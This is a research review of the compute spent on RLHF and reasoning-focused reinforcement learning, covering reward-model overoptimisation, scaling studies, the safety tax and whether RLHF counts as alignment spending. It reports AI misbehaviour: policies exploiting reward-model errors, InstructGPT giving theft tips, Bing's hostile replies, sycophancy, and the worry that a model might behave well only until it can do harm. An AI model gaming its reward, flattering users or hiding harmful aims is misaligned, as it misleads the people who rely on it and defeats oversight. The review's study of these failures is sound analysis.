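DeepSeek-V3.2's developers assembled about 85,000 agent tasks, in which the model uses tools over many steps: 50,275 for web search, 24,667 for repairing software, 5,908 for solving problems by running code, and 4,417 for general work such as planning a trip. An experimental version, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, trained only on reasoning data. It scored 96.0% on a 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 93.1% for the standard model, and its answers averaged 23,000 tokens, compared with 16,000. The responses InstructGPT generated during training were limited to about 1,000 tokens.

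Training on checkable tasks uses so much compute partly because the answers are longer, and partly because developers can often train for longer before the reward stops being reliable. Neither reason makes the training more useful for alignment.

Relative to pretraining, preference training could have stayed about as large as it was in 2022 while post-training as a whole grew. If general prompts took 18% of a reinforcement-learning budget equal to 10% of pretraining, they would use 1.8% of pretraining compute, the same share as InstructGPT's whole post-training. This is only an illustration, because DeepSeek has not published such a breakdown for DeepSeek-V3.2.

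Even with full records, it would be difficult to separate the computing used for alignment precisely from the rest. DeepSeek merged reasoning, agent and human-alignment training into one stage so that the model would not lose one set of skills while learning another. Some tasks also serve more than one purpose. The search data includes examples from DeepSeek's helpfulness training, and a model grades the answers for both accuracy and usefulness. Wilhelm and Kao recommend breaking computing down into rollouts, updates and scoring, but a compute log would not show whether a rollout teaches honesty or mathematics. A developer would also have to label each task by its purpose and count the tokens for each label.

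The evidence that checkable tasks drove the increase is strong but indirect. It comes from the kinds of tasks developers added, the length of the answers and the skills that improved. The clearest direct comparison is between Olmo 3's long reinforcement-learning run and its short DPO trials, but the model's last run also included some general conversation.

### What outsiders can't calculate

Companies with closed models usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, but in December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). That limit is about 320 times the compute used to pretrain GPT-3 and, by the 6N rule, about 30 times the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3.

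backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, based on a later clarification by McCandlish, that the ceiling also covers post-training. The ceiling alone doesn't determine how the total is split. A model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining and 10²⁴ of post-training would fit under it, with post-training at about 1% of pretraining. A model with 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of each would also fit, with post-training at 100% of pretraining. The statement covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's largest ones may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

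Test results don't show how much compute reinforcement learning used. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The article attributes the gains to reinforcement learning. However, better tasks or a more efficient algorithm could have the same effect as a longer run, and McCandlish credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms. The index also doesn't measure how well a model follows Anthropic's constitution.

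Even with a published total for the compute used in Claude's reinforcement learning, outsiders could not tell how much went to Constitutional AI, because the single stage that Kaplan describes serves many purposes. To estimate that share, they would need to know the number of rollouts for each purpose, their length, and the sizes of the models that generated and graded them.

The ratio could also rise for reasons unrelated to alignment. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan warns that limiting only pretraining could encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning. A company that did so would report a higher share of compute for post-training without doing any more safety work.

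Each token RLHF trains on can take several times as much computation as a pretraining token, but RLHF used only a small share of the total training compute for InstructGPT and DeepSeek-V3. Post-training has since come to use a substantial amount of compute, but people outside the companies can't tell whether RLHF and Constitutional AI have grown with it.

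## How does the cost grow with larger models and longer runs?

An RLHF run takes more compute when the model is larger or generates more text to learn from. Only the extra text raises RLHF's share of training compute, because model size cancels out of the ratio.

Suppose a developer runs RLHF with four models of equal size, as in the earlier example, and uses one billion rollout tokens. If the developer moves from a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens to a 70-billion-parameter model pretrained on 15 trillion, RLHF compute rises tenfold, from 1.4 × 10²⁰ to 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. Pretraining compute rises a hundredfold, because the model and its data each grow tenfold. RLHF compute therefore falls from 0.22% to 0.022% of pretraining compute. To keep the share at 0.22%, the developer would need to use ten billion rollout tokens for the larger model.

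A run can generate more rollout tokens by using more prompts, more answers per prompt or longer answers, and length has the most room to grow. A run with 256,000 rollouts of 1,000 tokens, the most that InstructGPT's settings allowed, would take about 0.006% of the compute for pretraining on 15 trillion tokens. Rollouts of 100,000 tokens would raise that to 0.6%, and rollouts of a million tokens to 6%. These figures exclude the extra compute that attention requires for long texts. Whether such a run improves the model depends on how long the reward remains a good measure of answer quality.

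### Overoptimisation

The reward model is the weak point in RLHF. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a policy can be optimised against a reward model before its answers get worse. Having people judge every version of every policy would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised policies against the proxies and checked the gold reward.

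They tracked how far each policy had moved from its starting point. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the policy's own answers of the log ratio in RLHF's drift penalty. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward R follows

R = d × (α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

R = d × (α − β d) for best-of-n

Best-of-n requires no training. The model writes n answers, and the software keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In both formulas, α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. The reward peaks at d = α/2β for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning, then declines. The proxy's score keeps rising past the peak, so a developer who watches only that score will miss the decline.

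When Gao and colleagues ran reinforcement learning without a drift penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The distance d therefore grew roughly in proportion to the steps, and so to the compute. The first formula can then be read as describing the return on RLHF compute, which rises, flattens and then turns negative.

A larger reward model postpones the peak. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, α was nearly the same for every size of reward model, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. Small changes in β matter a good deal. If α is 1, lowering β from 0.40 to 0.35 moves the peak from d = 4.5 to d = 6.4 and raises the best gold reward from 1.8 to 2.2. (These values are only an illustration.)

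More comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons made no difference, but using four times as many comparisons gave a much better result, so the experiment was limited by the number of new comparisons rather than by compute.

A larger policy did not make a longer run worthwhile. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, and its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point. The drift penalty helped only by stopping the policy earlier. At any distance, the gold reward was no higher with the penalty than without it, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

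Developers can go further by collecting new comparisons as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, would add βd log k to the final reward. Four rounds would add about 1.4βd and sixteen about 2.8βd. They did not test this, and the calculation assumes α and β stay the same in every round. If it is right, a longer run mainly requires more labels, which in turn require more compute.

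Another partial remedy is to use several reward models together, as in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Scoring with five full-size reward models instead of one raises the loop's compute from 20N to 28N FLOP per token.

The experiment uses a model in place of people, which makes it cleaner than real RLHF. People sometimes choose answers that only look right, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up misses this second source of error. The exact values of α and β are therefore a poor guide to those for a commercial model. The rise and fall seems more general, since the constitutional models of 2022 also got worse with too much reinforcement learning.

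### The return on more comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple picture. Every possible answer has a true quality drawn from a bell curve, and the comparisons help the policy to pick a good one. The best of 1,000 random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, at most 3.7 standard deviations above the mean. For a million draws the limit is 5.3. In general, with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K,

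gain ≤ σ √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where σ is the spread of true quality and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If K is too low, the policy doesn't use everything the comparisons could teach it. If K is too high, the policy starts to exploit the reward model's errors. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by only about 2.3.

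The researchers varied M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxies, from 600 to 300,000. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold reward, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. Log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence is much stronger for slow growth than for this exact formula. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises it by about 9%, while the cost of labelling and of training the reward model rises tenfold.

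Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a reweighting of stored answers instead of reinforcement learning, and they used no human labels. They note that methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO, show the same rise and fall, citing *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024).

### Does RLHF improve with scale?

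In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) applied the ordinary RLHF procedure to policies of about 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters. They trained the reward model on human preferences and on labels marking answers to mathematics and programming problems as right or wrong. Most of their tests measured reasoning, so the study is only partly about preferences.

Sampling more answers per prompt helped at first, with most of the gain between one and four answers. The table gives the 9-billion-parameter policy's average score on five reasoning and knowledge tests after PPO training. The policy averaged 50.7 before reinforcement learning.

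| Size of reward model | 4 answers per prompt | 16 answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| 32 billion parameters | 53.5 | 53.6 |

Going from 4 answers to 16 roughly quadruples the compute of the loop. Switching to the larger reward model adds only about 26%, by the 2N and 6N rules, if the value model stays at 9 billion parameters. Yet the larger reward model improved results by 1.2 points, compared with 0.7 for the extra answers.

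That advantage did not extend to preferences. On AlignBench's tests of general conversation in Chinese, the smaller reward model gave better results, and scores fell when the researchers sampled 16 answers. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger reward model learned the noise in the preference data. With more than 200,000 prompts available, the reward kept rising throughout training, but scores on most reasoning tests improved early and then barely changed.

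Larger policies gained less. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. This may be partly because a stronger model starts with fewer mistakes to correct, and a reward model much smaller than the policy may not be able to improve it much. Gao and colleagues' comparison of two policies showed the same pattern with preferences alone.

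Adding more prompts can even lower performance. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), overall performance fell noticeably when the researchers raised the proportion of newly collected training data from 10% to 20% or 50%, a drop they attribute to a shortage of good prompts. Together with the AlignBench results, this suggests that a developer cannot count on a larger RLHF run to produce a better-behaved model, though neither study used the training methods of 2026.

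### Scaling curves for checkable tasks

A program that checks a mathematical answer doesn't become less accurate as the policy changes, so the reward stays reliable for longer. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how performance then grows. For a fixed model and set of problems, they fitted the curve

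R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / ( 1 + (C_mid / C)^B )

where C is the compute used so far, R₀ the starting pass rate and A the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the climb is. In one set of comparisons, B was about 2 for the team's preferred recipe, ScaleRL. With that value, the model has made 80% of its gain at twice C_mid, 94% at four times and 99% at ten times.

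The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek used for reinforcement learning on its experimental model R1-Zero. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted performance over the next 50,000, measured on 1,000 problems kept out of training. The fitted ceiling for ScaleRL was a pass rate of 0.61. Based on three repeated runs, the uncertainty in such ceilings is about 0.02.

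These runs also reach diminishing returns, but performance levels off instead of falling, and developers can raise that ceiling in several ways. Larger batches and a limit of 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 both slowed early progress but led to a higher ceiling. Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, passed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Doing the last layer's arithmetic at higher precision raised the ceiling of an early recipe from 0.52 to 0.61.

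Adding answers to the same problem is a less reliable way to use compute. Khatri and colleagues varied the number of answers per problem from 8 to 32 while keeping the total batch the same, and the curve hardly changed. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) reports that the best number of answers per problem rises with the sampling budget and then levels off. For runs with few training steps, it recommends covering more problems first.

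Longer answers and larger models both make each training step more expensive, but the higher ceiling gives a developer a reason to pay.

### The o1 and o3 curves

Commercial training runs are much larger, but companies rarely publish curves for them. OpenAI released two charts with o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. They plotted accuracy on a mathematics competition against reinforcement-learning compute and against inference compute, the compute the model uses while answering.

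In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated the slopes from these charts. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, raising accuracy from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training compute. A later chart for o1's successor, o3, fits this estimate, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

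Scaling up reinforcement learning added little to total training compute at first, because it started so small. Ord gives the example of a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute that raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. The table continues this calculation.

| Reinforcement-learning compute (pretraining = 1) | Total training compute | Increase in the total from the row above |
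|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, a further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to that point and that reinforcement learning could grow cheaply for only another one or two tenfold increases.

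Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions the slope because the original charts had only a few points and no numbers on the compute axis. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the total cost, and better algorithms and training tasks have probably steepened the curve since. Epoch AI cites experiments by Khatri and colleagues in which ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as ordinary GRPO's. On Ord's chart, doubling the slope would reduce the 10,000-fold increase to a 100-fold one. The ScaleRL experiments were far smaller than OpenAI's, so they show only that the slope can change this much.

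The objection doesn't change the figures in the table, because they don't depend on the slope. The slope determines how much ability a developer gets for the money. Ord's data end with GPT-5, released in August 2025, so they can't show how well reinforcement learning has scaled in newer models. They also don't cover preferences, because both sides of this exchange rely on tests of mathematics, science and programming.

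### Dividing a budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a better starting model and more reinforcement learning. Testing this trade-off on large language models would be extremely expensive, so Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on moves from human games, fine-tuned them on artificial lines of reasoning, and then trained them on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning. A model earned a reward only if every move in its solution was correct.

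For the main comparison, the team used models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, and saved copies of each at 8 to 11 different amounts of pretraining. A later copy gives reinforcement learning a stronger starting point but leaves less compute for training on the puzzles. The team looked for the combination of model size and pretraining, out of 36, that solved the most puzzles at each total compute budget.

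At small budgets, almost everything should go to pretraining. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. The researchers then fitted a formula to all the runs:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × ( log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref )

Here L is the pretraining loss (how badly the model predicts unseen games), T is the number of pretraining tokens, C_RL is the compute for reinforcement learning and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The first term is the performance the model would reach with C_ref of reinforcement learning. The second term adds g for every tenfold increase in C_RL, and g is larger for models with more pretraining.

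If each tenfold increase in pretraining compute also added a constant amount, a, the best share for reinforcement learning would be g/(a + g) at every budget. In the chess experiments, the best share rises with the budget because each tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds less than the one before. Under the fitted formula, it rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million.

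These are shares of FLOP. If reinforcement learning used chips as inefficiently as in the timed mathematics run described earlier, 28% of the FLOP would take about 58% of the chip-hours. The best split between pretraining and reinforcement learning also depends on the goal. When Shen and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, more reinforcement learning often helped little, and additional pretraining was the better use of compute.

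A second experiment trained 14 saved copies of a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematics. The copies had between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of pretraining, and those with more again improved faster and reached higher final performance. This supports the two relationships behind the formula, but the team did not determine the best split for mathematics.

*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) uses mathematics alone and reaches a different conclusion, that reinforcement learning wastes most of its early compute unless fine-tuning comes first. The paper assumes that pretraining finds the useful features of the data, fine-tuning corrects every decision with somewhat unreliable labels, and reinforcement learning gives a reward only if a whole series of decisions is right. With six decisions, a model that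 gets each one right 60% of the time earns a reward in 5% of attempts, compared with 53% for a model that gets each one right 90% of the time.

In this model, the best split of the budget gives pretraining the largest share. Reinforcement learning's share rises at first as the total budget grows, then falls. This is because more fine-tuning helps the later reinforcement learning reach higher final performance, which makes the extra fine-tuning worthwhile at large budgets. Less reliable labels shift the best split back towards reinforcement learning.

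The two results conflict less than they seem to. Shen and colleagues used the same fine-tuning recipe throughout, so their experiment could not show a shift in compute from reinforcement learning to fine-tuning. Patel and colleagues let all three stages vary, but they used single-layer networks with frozen pretrained features and assumed that good labels cost nothing. The chess experiments are better evidence that reinforcement learning should get a growing share of compute at first. We don't yet know whether that share eventually falls in real language models.

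The answer may also depend on whether developers keep the training stages separate. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mixed ordinary text and the model's own successful answers in the same training process. With a 124-million-parameter model on logic puzzles, mixing gave better accuracy than the conventional sequence of stages at the largest budgets, but worse accuracy at medium ones. If developers adopt such mixtures, it will be harder to say which compute belongs to which stage.

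### Extrapolating from small models

The table sets out where the reward came from in each study and how far the researchers checked a prediction against new results.

| Study | Source of the reward | Largest model in the reinforcement-learning experiments | Prediction checked outside the fitted range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Preferences of a stand-in model | 6 billion parameters | Best-of-n, from 1,000 to 60,000 answers |
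| Aouad and colleagues | Preferences of a stand-in model | None | None |
| Hou and colleagues | Human preferences and correct answers | About 200 billion | None |
| Khatri and colleagues | Correct answers | Llama 4 Scout | From 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours |
| Shen and colleagues | Correct moves and answers | 1 billion | None |
| Song and colleagues | Correct answers | 0.76 billion | None |

The successful predictions extended a curve for the same model, and none used a small model's curve to forecast a much larger model. The chess runs used up to about 10²⁰ FLOP, a millionth of the 10²⁶ FLOP that Anthropic gives as a ceiling for most of its 2026 models, so the best share of 28% at the smaller scale can't be used as an estimate for the larger one. Khatri and colleagues also found that some recipes that lead at small compute budgets fall behind at large ones. Song and colleagues say that their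 comparison does not establish a predictive scaling law.

*Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) is the closest attempt to carry a result about preference training from small models to large ones. It covers helpfulness and summarising as well as mathematics, with models of up to 14 billion parameters. But it addresses how to split a budget for annotated data between fine-tuning and later training, mainly DPO, so it doesn't show how much compute RLHF should get relative to pretraining.

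The overoptimisation experiments give indirect evidence of how RLHF compute grows with model size. If a larger policy reaches peak performance at about the same distance from its starting point, the useful number of rollouts stays roughly constant for a given reward model. RLHF compute then grows in proportion to policy size, while pretraining compute grows with both size and data, so the best share of compute for RLHF falls. New human judgments, better reward models or much longer tasks could reverse this, though a larger compute budget alone probably could not.

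## Does compute spent on RLHF count as alignment spending?

Some compute spent on RLHF counts as alignment spending, but the amount depends on how a company separates alignment from product development. Researchers devised RLHF and Constitutional AI to make models do what people intend, and the same training turns a text predictor into an assistant that people will pay for. When a training run rewards coding, helpfulness and harmlessness together, reasonable rules for dividing the compute can put the alignment share between 4% and 30%.

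### The case for counting it

InstructGPT was a project of OpenAI's alignment team. Ouyang and colleagues contrast it with the fine-tuning on human data that companies routinely do to make a model perform well on the companies' own tasks. They wanted a model that acts on its users' intentions, and they judged it by whether it was helpful, honest and harmless.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) gives a longer-term reason for the RLHF work he began at OpenAI in 2017. He argues that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people judge its actions by their likely consequences and train it to act in ways they rate highly. He expected basic RLHF to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a capable system might behave well only until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. But researchers needed a working version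 before they could study such failures. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, also reuse parts of RLHF.

The training changed behaviour that matters for safety. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On tasks that required it to stick to a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, though it was no less biased. Constitutional training has since shaped refusals and character, and it made misaligned actions much rarer in Anthropic's tests of Claude.

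InstructGPT's labelers put helpfulness first during training. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations, though they called these "what we really care about". The trained model usually did what it was told, even when that could cause harm. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it offered tips, while GPT-3 continued with more questions. When told to be as offensive as possible, it was more toxic than GPT-3. Whether this obedience makes a model safer depends on who is using it.

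### The case against

RLHF was also a good investment for OpenAI's business, because it improved the model in ways that a company with no interest in safety would have wanted too. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3 on prompts that came largely from OpenAI's customers. About 46% of those prompts asked for a piece of writing, 12% were open questions and 11% asked for ideas.

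*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) converts improvements from further training into equivalent increases in pretraining compute. Suppose a model pretrained with compute C reaches a certain score after further training, and a model without that training would need pretraining compute C′ to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means the further training raised the score as much as using five times the pretraining compute would have.

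For InstructGPT, they estimate a gain of more than 3,900 on following instructions, more than 130 on three other benchmarks, and nothing on many others. They put the cost at 0.31% of pretraining compute. (This is lower than the 1.8% that OpenAI's own figures imply, mainly because it leaves out the pretraining text that OpenAI mixed into the run.)

The figure of 3,900 is the product of 30 and 130. Fine-tuning on written answers helped more than a 30-fold increase in model size, and reinforcement learning then helped more than a 130-fold increase. The largest GPT-3 in these tests was about 130 times the size of the smallest, so the tests could not check the product directly. A footnote to the same estimate multiplies 4 by 130 instead, which gives 520. Davidson and colleagues call the 3,900 figure overly optimistic, because the test measured the same human preferences that the training had optimised.

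They also warn that a large gain may only mean that pretraining does little for the score in question. TruthfulQA is one of the three benchmarks with a gain above 130. An automatic grader rated 19% of answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 as truthful and informative, and only 25% from the 175-billion-parameter version, so even a modest improvement was equivalent to an enormous amount of pretraining. RLHF supplied something on that test that a larger model did not, which looks more like alignment than a way to save pretraining compute.

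### What the training costs in ability

If alignment training made models worse at everything else, a company's willingness to do it would be good evidence of concern for safety. InstructGPT did lose ability at first. These are scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in each prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
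| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reasoning about a passage (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Everyday common sense (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The pretraining text recovered less of the lost performance when the prompt contained no examples. In that setting, the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1 and recovered only to 15.2. Using the pretraining text also doubled the training time and lowered the share of truthful and informative answers from 75% to 69%.

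More recent measurements disagree about whether there is a loss and how large it is. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the "safety tax" as an inevitable effect of fine-tuning on safety data. It cites work showing that RLHF reduced performance on translation, reading comprehension and question answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a large loss in a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model after fine-tuning it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, which were either short and direct or preceded by long reasoning.

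| Version of the model | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers to harmful questions | Training time on eight chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% | – |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% | – |
| Then trained on direct refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% | 10 minutes |
| Then trained on reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% | 15 minutes |

Training the model on direct refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it also erased everything the model had gained from reasoning training. The refusal training took about 1.3 GPU-hours, so the most drastic change to the model's safety and ability would barely show up in a measure based on compute.

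The trade-off seemed unavoidable to Huang and colleagues, but they tested only two datasets, both with supervised fine-tuning. One of their results suggested it might be avoidable. A model that shared its origins with the reasoned refusals lost only about 1 point on a science test after training on them, though its harmful answers also fell less. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) builds on this by rewriting safety data to resemble what the model itself would write. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% for direct refusals and 21.2% for another dataset. Reasoning declined more when the data were further from the model's own style.

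Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, changed the training algorithm instead. Their reinforcement learning draws on safety problems and reasoning problems in the same step. Each kind produces its own gradient for adjusting the parameters. If the safety gradient g_s and the reasoning gradient g_r conflict, so that their product g_s · g_r is negative, the safety update will damage reasoning. The algorithm then replaces g_s with

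g_s − ( (g_s · g_r) / |g_r|² ) × g_r

which removes the part that opposes g_r and keeps the rest. If g_r is (0, 1) and g_s is (3, −1), for example, the corrected safety gradient is (3, 0). They report better safety with no loss of general reasoning in models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. The mathematical guarantee is weaker than that, since it covers only the first-order effect of each small step.

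Other studies found both gains and losses in ability from alignment. In *QA-LIGN* (2025), rewards based on a constitution made a model safer and raised its accuracy on school mathematics problems by 4.09% over the version without safety training. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), strengthening alignment lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the same mathematics test from 82.2 to 65.5, while its TruthfulQA score rose from 56.4 to 61.1. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports only a marginal effect on general ability from adding alignment data to pretraining. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that such studies measure different things and together give no reason to assume a loss is unavoidable. The size of the loss seems to depend mostly on the data and the algorithm. A company that avoids it may simply have better engineers, so its alignment training is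 weak evidence of what it is willing to sacrifice.

### Would companies have done it anyway?

Some people in AI safety argue that RLHF research did harm by making AI more profitable and so bringing dangerous systems closer. Christiano replied in January 2023 that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He argued that training on good example answers worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed RLHF by the time it mattered more to profits. His "wild guess" was that early RLHF work had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

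ChatGPT had come out two months earlier, and one critic commenting on the post cited it as a counterexample. The critic argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's success was worth roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano attributed more of the success to the chat format, the easy access and the public not having noticed how good language models already were. They disagreed less than it first appeared, because the critic put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano guessed that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while the critic guessed eight to sixteen weeks.

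The best evidence in the discussion was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious for hostile replies in early 2023. The critic believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and took its behaviour as a sign that the alternatives to RLHF were not good enough for a commercial product. Another participant blamed careless training. Nobody cited a controlled comparison, and the critic's claim about how Microsoft trained the chatbot was an outsider's guess.

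For accounting purposes, Christiano's more important point is that someone was bound to develop RLHF sooner or later. Before 2017, by Christiano's account, most machine-learning researchers thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, so a purely commercial laboratory would probably not have spent money on RLHF then. Today RLHF is a standard part of making a chatbot. Christiano also rejects the idea that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment, and prefers work on specific failures, such as rare but catastrophic mistakes, or cases where a model seems to have information that it leaves out of its answers.

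*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay, treats commercial appeal as an advantage because, if alignment makes a system more capable, competition will push every developer to adopt it, even those who care little about safety. The essay's main example is RLHF. It quotes Anthropic's 2022 finding that alignment training made large models more capable, while models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost some ability.

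Readers of the essay raised several objections. One argued that the gain comes from rewarding helpfulness. If the people or the constitution guiding the training ignored harmlessness, the model would probably be at least as capable, and users already complain about refusals. Another reader pointed out that alignment still has a cost if a company could buy more capability by spending the same money elsewhere. A third noted that useful by-products from alignment research do not show that safe AI is easier to build than dangerous AI. The authors accepted this last point, but maintained that some alignment techniques might be the most cost-effective way to improve certain abilities.

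The objection about helpfulness is the most useful one for measuring spending, because it divides RLHF into two parts, helpfulness and harmlessness, with different commercial value. It also suggests an experiment: training one model for helpfulness alone and another for both, then comparing their abilities. If the essay is right about RLHF as a whole, all companies would pay for it out of self-interest, which is good for safety but makes RLHF compute a poor way to judge them.

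### Safety tests that track capability

A company could answer that its training should be judged by results, and that its models score well on alignment tests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether such tests measure anything other than general ability. They gathered 26 chat models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and combined them into one capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that best captures the differences between models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then correlated each safety test's ranking of the models with the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test.

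| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Good conversation, as judged by a model | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers that people prefer | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks to get round refusals | −31.4% | −15.2% |
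| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| Biosecurity questions | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. About half of the safety tests that Ren and colleagues studied correlated closely with capability, so a company could improve its scores on those tests just by pretraining a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety. They call this "safetywashing".

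MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are the tests closest to what RLHF optimises, which is how much people prefer an answer. Ren and colleagues describe the argument that optimising for these preferences is "business alignment", because they mostly concern tasks such as summarising text and completing code. High scores on these two tests are therefore weak evidence that a company's preference training has made its models safer. Resisting jailbreaks and not flattering users would be better evidence, because greater capability alone does not seem to produce either.

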